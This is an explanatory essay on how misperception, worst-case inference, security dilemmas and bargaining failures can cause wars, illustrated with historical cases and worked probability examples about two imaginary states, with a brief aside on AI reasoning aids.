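# Misperception and cognitive bias as explanations of international conflict

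## What counts as a misperception and when it causes a war

Some scholars of international relations trace many wars to leaders' errors, such as misreading an adversary's intentions, assuming the worst, or overrating their own chances of winning. Critics answer that governments can judge each other accurately and still fight, because their interests clash or because neither can rely on the other to keep a bargain. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Psychology and Security* that the analysis of most foreign policy disputes should start by asking whether the hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, which each side brings about by trying to make itself secure.

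Real cases can mix the two. Jervis's example is Japan in the 1930s, whose leaders sought control over raw materials in China and Southeast Asia because they expected a war with the West and wanted to be self-sufficient when it came. Their motive was security, but Britain and the United States were reluctant to let them have what they thought they needed for it. Jervis doubts that a better understanding of Japan's fears would have been enough to avoid war.

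The study of such errors took shape in the 1960s. In 1968 the psychologist Ralph White published *Nobody Wanted War*, and Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* discussed the mistakes states tend to make about one another's intentions. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* drew on the psychology of the preceding decade, which largely neglected emotion. Jervis later thought this approach too narrow and gave more weight to people's need to avoid painful choices between things they value. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Jack Levy, 1983) sorted the errors by type and traced how each could lead to war. In *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of 2018 MIT lecture notes, Stephen Van Evera looks beyond the individual mind to armed forces that exaggerate foreign threats to justify their demands on society, and to governments that spread flattering myths about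 the national past.

Why wars happen also matters to people concerned with artificial intelligence, because bad judgement or bad aims can lead someone to misuse an AI system that faithfully follows instructions. AI reasoning aids, which help a person forecast or check assumptions but leave the decision to them, might correct the judgement without changing the aims.

### Kinds of error and their routes to war

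A misperception is a false belief about another state's aims, strength or likely response, or about the consequences of one's own policy. A cognitive bias is a tendency to err more often in one direction than the other, so a single mistake is not enough to identify one. Secretary of State Dean Acheson's belief during the Korean War that China's leaders understood they were in no danger from the American troops advancing towards their border was a misperception. Jervis (1988) also judges in *War and Misperception* that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, which is a claim about bias.

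Resolve is how much cost a state will bear rather than give way. A rival can count a state's divisions correctly and still be wrong about its resolve. (To speak of what a state believes is shorthand, of course. The beliefs belong to the people who make its policy, and they may disagree.)

White listed six forms of misperception, including a demonic image of the enemy, military overconfidence and a lack of empathy. Levy objected that the list mixed errors with their causes. A lack of empathy may explain why a leader misjudges an enemy, but it is not itself a belief about the enemy. Levy instead classifies misperceptions by what leaders misjudge, which can be the capabilities or intentions of an adversary or a third state. A summary of Levy's article on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021) describes how each type can lead to war.

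Leaders who underrate an adversary's strength expect a quick victory, and few governments start wars they do not believe they can win. Morale, leadership and doctrine are especially easy to misjudge. Overconfidence is not sufficient for war, because leaders must also think the prize worth the losses. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when states disagree about their relative strength. Levy criticised him for leaving out both the value of the stakes and the less damaging means, such as economic pressure, by which a state might pursue them. Overrating an adversary's strength can also lead to war. Leaders may start an arms race by trying to close a gap that does not exist, or they may make concessions that the adversary takes as a sign that they are unwilling to fight.

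Leaders can also misjudge an adversary's intentions in either direction. Those who overestimate its hostility often do so through worst-case inference, assuming that the most hostile reading of an ambiguous act is the true one. They may then strike first to prevent an attack that nobody had planned, or arm and threaten until the adversary does the same, a pattern scholars call a spiral. Leaders who underestimate hostility or resolve may issue threats expecting the other side to back down, and find that it fights, or they may fail to deter a war because they did not prepare for one.

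The danger with third states is misjudging which of them will join a war. A government that expects them to stay neutral plans for a local war but may end up in a general one. Governments also take risks they would otherwise avoid when they wrongly count on an ally. Levy attributes both mistakes to a misreading of the third state's interests.

Levy excluded wrong expectations about the future from the definition of misperception, though he accepted that they matter in their own right. Jervis includes them, and the Vietnam War suggests why. American leaders said that they were fighting less to save South Vietnam than to prevent its loss from greatly increasing communist influence across the region and destroying faith in American resolve. In Jervis's judgement, neither consequence followed. An account that left out errors about consequences would omit the belief that American leaders gave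 as their main reason for fighting.

Jervis also divides errors about intentions in a way that Levy does not. An observer may misread a government's motives, or may read them correctly but misunderstand the situation the government faces. After an unwelcome surprise, leaders usually conclude that they misread the motives. Jervis thought it worth exploring whether mistakes about the situation are more common.

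According to the blog's summary, Levy considered exaggerating an adversary's hostility the most common misperception, but thought the most likely causes of war were military overconfidence, underestimating the chance that outsiders would intervene, and underestimating the costs. Jervis's worst case is when leaders exaggerate an adversary's hostility and underestimate its strength, because they then see both a reason to fight and a prospect of winning.

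### False beliefs and unreasonable ones

Jervis separates two standards for judging a belief, because whether a belief is true does not show how carefully an analyst reached it. The outcome standard is how accurate the belief later proved to be. The process standard is how reasonable it was, given the information available at the time.

An accurate perception does not necessarily come from better reasoning. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. British military officials generally disagreed, and Vansittart was right. He explained this by saying "I knew the Germans better", but Jervis sees no clear sign that his conclusion rested on sounder reasoning or more evidence than the opposing view.

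A misperception is a belief that turns out to be wrong, whether or not it was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable affects the remedy, because better reasoning can help a leader who drew a poor inference from good evidence but helps much less when a leader reasoned well from evidence that a rival had faked.

Levy preferred to identify misperceptions simply by asking whether a belief was correct, but he added conditions for estimates of the military balance because luck helps to decide wars. He counted a wrong estimate as a misperception only if there was also evidence that leaders ignored the uncertainties, that psychological, institutional or cultural factors distorted the estimate, or that it was grossly wrong and chance had played no significant part.

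Beliefs stated as probabilities are even harder to identify as errors. Jervis points out that an adviser who gives an event a 90 per cent chance may have been right even if it does not happen. An adviser who makes ten independent forecasts at 90 per cent, all of them sound, has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one fail. A single failure is some evidence of error, since it is five times as likely if the event's true chance was 50 per cent as if it was 90, but it is not conclusive. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, requires many forecasts, and political situations rarely repeat themselves.

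War tests estimates of strength to some extent, but intentions may stay unclear even when historians have all the records. One reason is that an intention, as Jervis uses the term, covers how a state feels it will act across a wide range of circumstances, most of which never arise. Levy adds that leaders often have no settled plan and decide as events develop. In that case, an observer who thinks they have a master plan has misperceived them, even if they end up doing what the observer feared.

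### The counterfactual test

Under the counterfactual test, a false belief held before a war counts as a cause of the war only if correcting it would have prevented the war.

Suppose a state called Orla claims a port held by its neighbour, Tarn. The port is worth 100 to Orla, and a war would cost Orla 20. Orla's leaders think they have an 80 per cent chance of taking the port, but the true figure is 50 per cent. They therefore value war at 0.8 × 100 − 20, or 60, when its correct value is 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30. Tarn offers a share of the port's revenue that is worth 10 to Orla, and will go no higher. Orla attacks. Its leaders' large error did not cause the war, because 30 is also more than 10 and they would have attacked even if they had known the true odds. If Tarn had offered 40, the error would have caused the war, because Orla's leaders would have turned down a settlement that was better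 for them than fighting.

In this dispute the mistake matters only for offers between 30 and 60. Whatever its leaders believe about the odds, Orla fights if offered less than 30 and settles if offered more than 60. The political scientist Arthur Stein argued in 1982 that misperception leads to conflict only in a narrow range of situations like this one. Levy accepted that the range might be narrow in theory but replied that real disputes might fall inside it quite often, which theory alone cannot settle.

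The arithmetic is easy because only one belief changes. In a real dispute, Tarn's leaders might notice that Orla had lost confidence and cut their offer from 40 to 25, and then correcting Orla's belief would no longer bring peace. Historians cannot rerun a real case with one belief changed, so they argue about whether misperception caused the war. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that Britain and France inflated a trivial quarrel by trying to resolve it. Blainey answered that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning. In his account, each side also misperceived the other, at first underrating its willingness to fight, but that error explains why the fighting started small, not why the two countries were at odds.

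A belief can also result from the moves toward war. Jervis observes that leaders who have committed to a policy tend to persuade themselves that it will succeed, and may distort information about the other side to do so. Correcting such an estimate might change little, because the leaders had already made their decision. Levy raises a similar doubt about pre-emptive attacks, since whatever produced the crisis may have caused both the exaggerated fear and the attack. Levy also warns that analysts must specify the date of the belief they are judging, because a false belief can become true if a government wrongly thinks its neighbour is hostile, arms itself, and thereby makes the neighbour hostile.

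Correcting a misperception does not always favour peace. Van Evera thinks misperception raises the risk of war on balance, but notes that states unaware of their own insecurity may refrain from wars they would start if they knew the truth. Jervis suggests that an exaggerated fear of losing control in a crisis helps keep governments from the brink of war. Peaceful relations have been studied less. Jervis suspects that they owe more to routine and constraint than to accurate perception. If so, finding misperceptions before a war is little evidence that they caused it until someone has looked for them in countries that stayed at peace.

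### Why losing a war does not prove a mistake

Jervis believes that misperception accompanies almost every war, but he rejects the argument that, since every war has a loser that would have done better not to fight, at least one side must have miscalculated.

Most leaders who choose war are gambling, and a sound gamble can fail. Let *p* be the chance of victory, *W* the value of winning, *L* the value of losing and *C* the value of making the concessions that would avoid war. Fighting is the better choice whenever *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *C*. If victory is worth 100, defeat 0 and concession 10, fighting is better at any chance of victory above 10 per cent. Leaders who correctly put their chances at 20 per cent expect to lose, but they should still fight because the expected value of fighting is 20. Jervis writes that for such a gamble to make sense, the gains from victory must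 be large and the losses from defeat not much greater than those from conceding.

When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders knew they might lose. The army gave itself an even chance of winning. The navy expected to lose half its forces and hoped to destroy the Russian fleet with the other half, and the emperor's most trusted advisers expressed no confidence in the result. Japan's leaders attacked because their military position was getting worse and because victory would bring influence over their neighbours. Japan won, but a defeat would not have shown that its leaders had misjudged the odds.

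Jervis argues that a government might even rationally fight a war it was certain to lose. Some societies have valued fighting for its own sake. A state that must give up territory either way may prefer to lose it in battle, for honour or because its leaders think that even a short, unsuccessful war would unite the country. It may also want to impress others, since a doomed fight shows resolve as well as weakness. Similarly, a large chain store that cuts its prices to ruin a small competitor loses money on that contest but may scare off the next challenger, provided that others believe it would do the same again. Jervis concedes that examples of this last motive seem rare.

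An attacker can also judge its odds correctly and still lose. This matters more in practice, because attackers lose often. Levy cites a count by J. David Singer and Melvin Small in which the state that started the war lost in 30 to 35 per cent of interstate wars since 1816. If every attacker had correctly put its chances of winning at two in three, about a third would still have lost.

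## How fear and worst-case inference can produce a war neither side wants

States may fight even when neither wants anything the other has. Each arms out of fear and takes the other's arms as a sign of hostile plans, until one decides that war is coming anyway and that it had better strike first. Japan's leaders in 1904, by contrast, wanted influence that they thought only a war would bring.

### The security dilemma

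The fear begins with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where people who fear burglars can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone else. Many weapons that protect one country can also hurt another. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid a foreign coast, stop a rival's trade or cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the British fleet.

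Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model the dilemma as a game between two states, each of which can act peacefully or aggressively. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each state and mutual aggression is worth 0. A state that acts aggressively towards a peaceful rival gets *g*, which is less than 1, so an ordinary state prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. A state that stays peaceful while its rival attacks loses *l*. Some states, however, are aggressive whatever their rival does, and neither side can be sure that its rival is not one of them.

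Let *μ* be the chance that the rival is one of these. If an ordinary rival would keep the peace, then staying peaceful is at least as good as aggression whenever

(1 − *μ*) − *μl* ≥ (1 − *μ*)*g*, which means *μ* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, the limit is one in three. A state that puts the chance of facing an aggressor at 40 per cent will therefore act aggressively, although it thinks its rival is probably as peaceful as itself. Peace is possible only if both states' estimates are below the limit. If one state's estimate is above it, the other knows that an attack is coming and acts aggressively too. Even when both estimates are below the limit, two ordinary states will still fight if they expect aggression from each other.

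Jervis gives most weight to the loss *l*, the harm a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and might have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, which threatened them in turn.

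On this view, the security dilemma is severe for some states and mild for others. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. But competition can stop well short of war, so his argument does not explain why only some rivals fight.

### How a spiral runs

Suppose the imaginary neighbours Orla and Tarn have no port to quarrel over this time. Orla's leaders are unsure what Tarn wants, so they enlarge their army as a precaution. They have no plan to attack and assume Tarn's leaders know this. But Tarn's leaders don't know it, so when they see a bigger army across the border, they enlarge their own. Orla's leaders think Tarn had nothing to fear, so they conclude it must be arming to attack, and they order a second build-up with more conviction than the first. Tarn's leaders, who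 reason in the same way, now feel they were right to worry.

Jervis finds two linked failures of empathy in leaders. They do not see that their own arms may alarm others, so they do not see that others may be arming out of fear. They then take a rival's protest as proof of its guilt. In 1949, at a Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed and referred anyone who felt threatened to the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. The comparison fails because, as Jervis explains, an alliance that can defend its members can also threaten an innocent outsider.

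Once leaders suspect a rival, they tend to overlook evidence that might reduce their suspicion. Jervis points out that crises and new weapons are dramatic, while restraint can look like nothing is happening. The withdrawal of Soviet troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression on American leaders. People are also inclined to blame a rival's conduct on its character and their own on circumstances, a bias psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

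### The advance to the Yalu

Acheson made a similar assumption about China in 1950, with worse results. As American and other United Nations troops advanced through North Korea that autumn towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, he saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself.

Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, describes a small minority in the State Department who worried about approaching the Yalu. Even officials who doubted that China would intervene grew more worried about its warnings and the intelligence reports. But the CIA and the more hawkish State Department officials still held the prevailing view that China would stay out of a full-scale war.

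General Charles Willoughby, intelligence chief to the American commander Douglas MacArthur, had already told Washington that his side had captured Chinese troops and that he believed organised Chinese units were in Korea. Yet on 28 October, according to a history reproduced on Korean War Online, he wrote that a full intervention was hard to believe because the best time for it had passed. By then the North Korean army was a remnant and American divisions were fully deployed. His reasoning would make sense if China wanted an easy victory, but if China feared an American army on its border, it had more reason to act as that army came closer.

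The Eighth Army advanced on 24 November, and strong Chinese forces attacked it shortly after dark on the 25th. According to Korean War Online's *Facing New Dilemmas*, Willoughby was still writing on the 26th of the enemy's "present non-aggressive attitude".

Jervis writes that because American leaders believed China had no reason for alarm, they could explain its intervention only by unremitting hostility to the United States. Inferences like this keep a spiral going. A government may recognise a rival's fear more easily when another country has caused it. India's government, watching from outside, had seen the Chinese point of view clearly, but when China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders thought the attack unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible.

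The advance toward the Yalu is a good example of failing to recognize an adversary's fear, but it is limited evidence of what that error can cause. Korea was already at war, so the case concerns how an existing war widened. To show that the error caused the widening, a historian would also have to show that Acheson's colleagues would have stopped the advance if they had understood China's fear, and that China would then have stayed out.

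### What a build-up is evidence of

How much should Orla's leaders learn from seeing Tarn arm? Say they begin by putting the chance that Tarn is hostile at 0.2. A hostile Tarn would arm with probability 0.9, and a frightened but peaceful one with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of seeing a hostile state arm by the chance of seeing any state arm:

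(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.27.

If Tarn arms a second time, the same calculation raises the probability that it is hostile from 0.27 to 0.36. The estimate rises slowly because frightened states also arm often, and Orla's leaders should still think Tarn is more likely to be peaceful than hostile.

Leaders who neglect fear think a peaceful state has little reason to arm, and put the probability that it would at only 0.1. The first build-up therefore raises their estimate that Tarn is hostile to 0.69, and the second raises it to 0.95. They started with the same opinion of Tarn as leaders who account for fear and saw the same events, but they are now almost certain that it is hostile.

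Excessive caution has a much smaller effect. Leaders who start out twice as suspicious of Tarn but understand fear correctly reach only 0.6.

| Orla's leaders | Chance they give that a peaceful Tarn would arm | Initial estimate that Tarn is hostile | After one build-up | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for fear | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Allow for fear but start out more suspicious | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
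| Neglect fear | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

If Orla's leaders had allowed properly for the chance that Tarn was arming out of fear, they would have had to start out 90 per cent sure that Tarn was hostile to become 95 per cent sure after two build-ups. Caution may well explain why Orla first armed, but a government can prepare for an attack while still thinking it unlikely. Worst-case inference would make a government certain that its rival was hostile. Neglecting the rival's fear would make it almost as certain, while looking like a sober response to evidence.

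Even 0.36 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that a frightened Tarn is no more likely to arm the second time than the first. That assumption is wrong if Orla has armed in between. The more Orla alarms Tarn, the less Orla can infer about Tarn's intentions from another build-up. If Orla's build-up raises the chance that a frightened Tarn arms again from 0.6 to 0.85, for example, Tarn's second build-up would move the estimate only from 0.27 to 0.28.

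Restraint is more informative. A hostile Tarn would not arm with probability 0.1 and a frightened one with probability 0.4, so if Tarn does not arm, the estimated probability that it is hostile falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

These probabilities are invented, and no government has a reliable figure for how often frightened states arm. The arithmetic shows that neglecting the other side's fear could drive a spiral by itself, but only evidence can show whether real leaders neglect it that badly. Jervis's judgement that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it suggests that they do, but it rests on his reading of cases, and historians pick their cases mostly from conflicts.

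### The case for arming when in doubt

Many officials would argue that mistaking a hostile rival for a peaceful one is more dangerous than the reverse. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, made this argument in 1974 when describing the senator's views. He said that Americans should build up their arms if they were in doubt about Soviet intentions. The build-up would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would only waste some money if it was peaceful.

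The argument for arming depends on the rival behaving the same way whatever the United States does. Suppose that a state called Orla would lose 100 if it faced a hostile rival, Tarn, unarmed and 40 if it were armed, and that the arms cost 5. If there is a 0.2 chance that Tarn is hostile, staying unarmed has an expected loss of 20. Arming has an expected loss of 5 + 0.2 × 40, or 13, so it looks like the better choice. But suppose Orla's arms would frighten a peaceful Tarn into an arms race, and Orla would lose 15 from that race, including the added risk of war. That adds 0.8 × 15, or 12, and brings the expected loss from arming to 25, so Orla would do better to stay unarmed.

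Officials comparing possible outcomes sometimes leave out the peaceful one. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that strongly biased the analysis.

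He thinks leaders who believe arming costs only money will also seek more security than they can get and neglect policies such as addressing a rival's legitimate grievances. Still, arming when in doubt is sometimes sensible. If Tarn is hostile and would arm anyway, Orla gains nothing by restraint and may leave itself open to attack.

### When conciliation is the danger

A deterrence failure is an attack that occurs because the attacker underestimated the defender's strength or resolve. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT teaching notes, describes how a well-meaning defender can cause one. The defender makes a concession, expecting it to satisfy the other side, but the other side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the defender finally stands firm, the other side does not believe its warnings and attacks. British policy towards Hitler before 1939 is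 the usual example.

Threats can also fail because the side making them misjudges what its opponent wants or expects. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes how President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops into a civil conflict in Cuba if the fighting led to raids on American property. Both factions believed that American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans and their property. In 1941 Japan's leaders were certain that attacking Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States, but many expected the war to stay limited and end in a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. American leaders did not know this, so they had no reason to try to change their minds.

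In the spiral model, threats bring on the war they were supposed to prevent, and conciliation is the safer policy. In the deterrence model, threats are safer because an ambitious state takes conciliation for weakness. Jervis argues that disputes over the two models are mostly about the adversary's intentions. Someone who accepts both accounts of how wars start must still decide whether a particular state is frightened or ambitious. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the economist Thomas Schelling stressed reassurance when writing about arms control and the danger of appearing weak when writing about deterrence.

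The political scientist Charles Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure states to American policy towards China and Russia. The standard prescription for dealing with greedy states is to strengthen American military advantages and communicate resolve, but if China and Russia are insecure, these measures can make them feel more threatened, which is the problem known as the security dilemma.

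The MIT notes suggest some ways to choose between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because that state assumes others know it too and so reads any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that sincerely believe they are victims. Conceding to a legitimate claim is less risky than conceding to an illegitimate one, because it sets a narrower precedent. It is also unwise to give up anything, such as territory or resources, that would help the other side take more.

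To apply these rules, governments need to know what the rival is thinking, and they seldom do. Some have considered simply asking, as the British discussed doing with Hitler. Jervis cites a historian who thought that even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had known that the British were reading them, he could have used the telegrams to deceive, and the British would have had no reason to believe them. Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the judgement behind them is wrong, which means combining credible threats with credible promises. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

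### Spirals without a mistake

The spirals described so far depend on at least one side being mistaken. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera uses the word more broadly for any conflict that feeds on itself, and classifies spirals by what the state taking the threatening steps understands.

In a tragic spiral, a state's leaders know that the measures they take will threaten a rival and probably provoke it, but they see no other way to be safe. The rival then responds as they expected. Van Evera prefers to call this a security dilemma conflict and keep the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels.

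Too much faith in threats can also cause a spiral. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay, who in his view wrongly believed that other states usually give way under pressure. When a threat makes the rival more hostile, such leaders decide it was too mild and try a stronger one. The remedy is to learn that threatened states resist more often than they give way.

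In the remaining kind of case, leaders do not realise that they are threatening anyone. They overlook or misunderstand a rival's interests, harm them by accident, and treat the rival's reaction as unprovoked. Van Evera's examples include the American advance to the Yalu in Korea and Russia's conduct before the Crimean War. He wants states to teach an honest history of their own behaviour and to study how their rivals see the world.

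Better judgement could prevent both kinds of blunder but not a tragic spiral, in which neither side has misjudged, so it is important to know how common tragic spirals are. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser separates build-ups that a state's surroundings require from "suboptimal" ones, where another policy would have served the state better. An arms race is therefore not enough to show that anyone has misjudged.

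*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, went further. Its model contains no psychological bias, yet build-ups still make rivals more afraid, and reasonably so. In the Orla example, leaders who allowed properly for fear still raised their estimate from 0.2 to 0.27 and then 0.36. If their limit is one in three, as in the earlier game, the second build-up takes them past it, and they turn aggressive without any error of reasoning.

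In Kydd's model, a state can also reduce this fear by holding back from arming to show that its aims are benign. Weak states and those that would lose heavily from an arms race or a war are especially likely to do so. Holding back must be risky enough to deter an aggressor from copying it, but not so risky that it deters a peaceful state too.

In later work Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between states that only want security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this. In one version of their game, the second state sees the first one's act imperfectly, so a peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive. Suppose this happens one time in ten, an aggressive act always looks aggressive, and the second state initially puts the probability that its rival is an aggressor at 0.2. A single hostile-looking act raises that estimate to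 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 0.71. Orla's leaders reached nearly the same figure through a false belief about peaceful states. Here the state is right about the error rate and reasons correctly from it, but may still retaliate against a peaceful rival. Such accidents remain dangerous even when they are rarer, because each hostile-looking act is then stronger evidence of aggression.

If the first state knows that the other side misread it, it can understand why the reply was hostile and try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful states will eventually learn to trust each other under these conditions. If the first state does not know, it cannot tell a frightened reply from an aggressive one, and the two may end up in permanent conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this kind of conflict can be common even when misread acts are very rare.

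The states in these models care only about the current round, so they have no reason to accept a risk now for the sake of peace later. In Kydd's two-round game, that reason can sometimes bring peace between states that would otherwise be too suspicious to try it. The models show that careful reasoning does not rule out a spiral. Neither these models nor Kydd's measures how often spirals have actually led to war.

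### When hostility reflects a real conflict

Two states can exchange increasingly angry threats without either misjudging the other. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Although this looks like a spiral and both sides held false beliefs, Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed how incompatible the two countries' goals already were. Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States would fight to stop it.

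Higonnet and Blainey disagree on the same point about the Seven Years' War. Britain and France grew more suspicious with each move and countermove, but if Blainey is right about what was at stake from the start, their suspicions were also becoming more accurate. Jervis does not choose between the two accounts and says that doing so would require detailed research and answers to hypothetical questions, above all what each government would have accepted before the fighting spread.

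A dispute may also become worth fighting over because a state that has spent money and prestige on it loses more by retreating than it would have lost by giving way at the beginning. In 1953 American intelligence agencies estimated how the Soviet Union and China would respond to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. They thought the communist governments would probably agree to one if they could see beforehand that the alternative was severe damage to their forces, their industry or the security of their borders. But the agencies expected that it would be very difficult to make that choice clear before the military action began, and that once it had begun, communist prestige would be more deeply involved and agreement harder to reach.

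## When differing estimates lead to war and when war needs no mistake

A real conflict of interests explains why two states have a dispute, but not why they go to war over it. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the prize it produces. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon calls this the central puzzle about war, because leaders know before the fighting starts that they will suffer losses and still fail to find a settlement that both prefer.

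The imaginary dispute between Orla and Tarn over a port contains the same puzzle. The port was worth 100, and at even odds war was worth 30 to Orla. Tarn would offer no more than 10, so Orla attacked, which required no mistake on its part. If the port was worth as much to Tarn and the war cost it as much, then war was worth only 30 to Tarn too. Tarn could have offered 40 and kept 60, twice what it could expect from war, so its low offer still needs an explanation.

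Fearon distinguishes three kinds of explanation for war. Biases may lead leaders to neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their actions could cause it. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Finally, leaders who weigh the costs and risks sensibly may still fail to settle. Most of his article concerns this third explanation, which does not depend on faulty reasoning.

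### The bargaining range

Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let *p* be Orla's chance of winning it in a war. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to Orla and Tarn, measured as shares of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *a* to Orla, which will accept any larger share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to Tarn, which will therefore give up any share smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any division that gives Orla between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war. With even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each side, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

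Resolve also affects how heavily a state weighs the damage from war, because the state judges that damage relative to the value of the prize. A state that cares little about the port sees even modest damage as a large loss and will give up more to avoid it.

Fearon's result requires leaders to recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. It also requires that they not prefer a gamble to a certain share of the prize with the same average value. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred the gamble, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

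The prize must also be divisible. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a dispute over which prince would rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon argues that governments can usually add money, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. When such deals are ruled out, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics more than the nature of the prize. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. For example, a lottery with the same odds as the war would spare them its costs. The difficulty is that the loser could still go to war.

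### How optimism removes the range

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so leaders have to bargain using their estimates. Suppose war would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the prize. Orla puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and insists on at least 0.6 of the prize. Tarn puts its own chance at 0.6 and insists on at least 0.5. Together they demand 1.1 times the prize, so no split can satisfy both.

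This is a case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. The excess optimism here is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1, or 0.3. Each side's minimum demand is its estimate minus its cost of war, so the two demands add up to 1 plus the excess optimism minus the combined costs. There is therefore no bargaining range when the excess optimism is greater than the combined costs, as it is here (0.3 against 0.2).

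Some mutual optimism is compatible with peace. If Orla's estimate were 0.6 and Tarn's 0.55, they would demand 0.5 and 0.45, which leaves 0.05 to bargain over. The greater the losses from war, the more optimistic the two sides can be and still reach a settlement. Mutual optimism is possible even when one side thinks it will probably lose. If Orla put its chance at only 0.4 and Tarn at 0.9, the excess would again be 0.3.

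The rule also shows how much correction peace requires. If Orla alone lowered its estimate from 0.7 to 0.55, it would accept 0.45, and a settlement would be possible even though Tarn still insisted on 0.5. Orla would then receive less than it had expected to win, which may be one reason a government would not welcome the correction.

Blainey, who made disagreement about relative strength the usual cause of war, blamed that disagreement largely on moods that distort military judgement. Fearon separates three possible sources. Leaders may overrate their own soldiers for emotional reasons. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. Or each side may know something about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Only this private information can explain a disagreement between perfectly rational leaders, since with identical information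 they should reach the same estimate.

### Why leaders cannot simply compare notes

If secrets were the only obstacle, the two governments could share them, agree on the odds and find a bargain. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants the best terms it can get. A weak state gains by appearing strong, and a strong one may have to hide its plans if they are to work. In his model, if a state loses nothing by making a statement, the statement has no effect on the risk of war. Every kind of state would make whichever statement led its rival to demand the least, so the rival learns nothing from it.

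Russia and Japan disagreed in this way in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese army put its own chances at even, so the two estimated probabilities of winning added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far a decade of reform and training had improved its own largely untested army. The Russians refused to make real concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders could not easily correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

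The Russians were badly wrong, but the Japanese had much of the evidence that would have corrected them. Contempt may also have contributed to the error. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, found that many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, though he suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this view.

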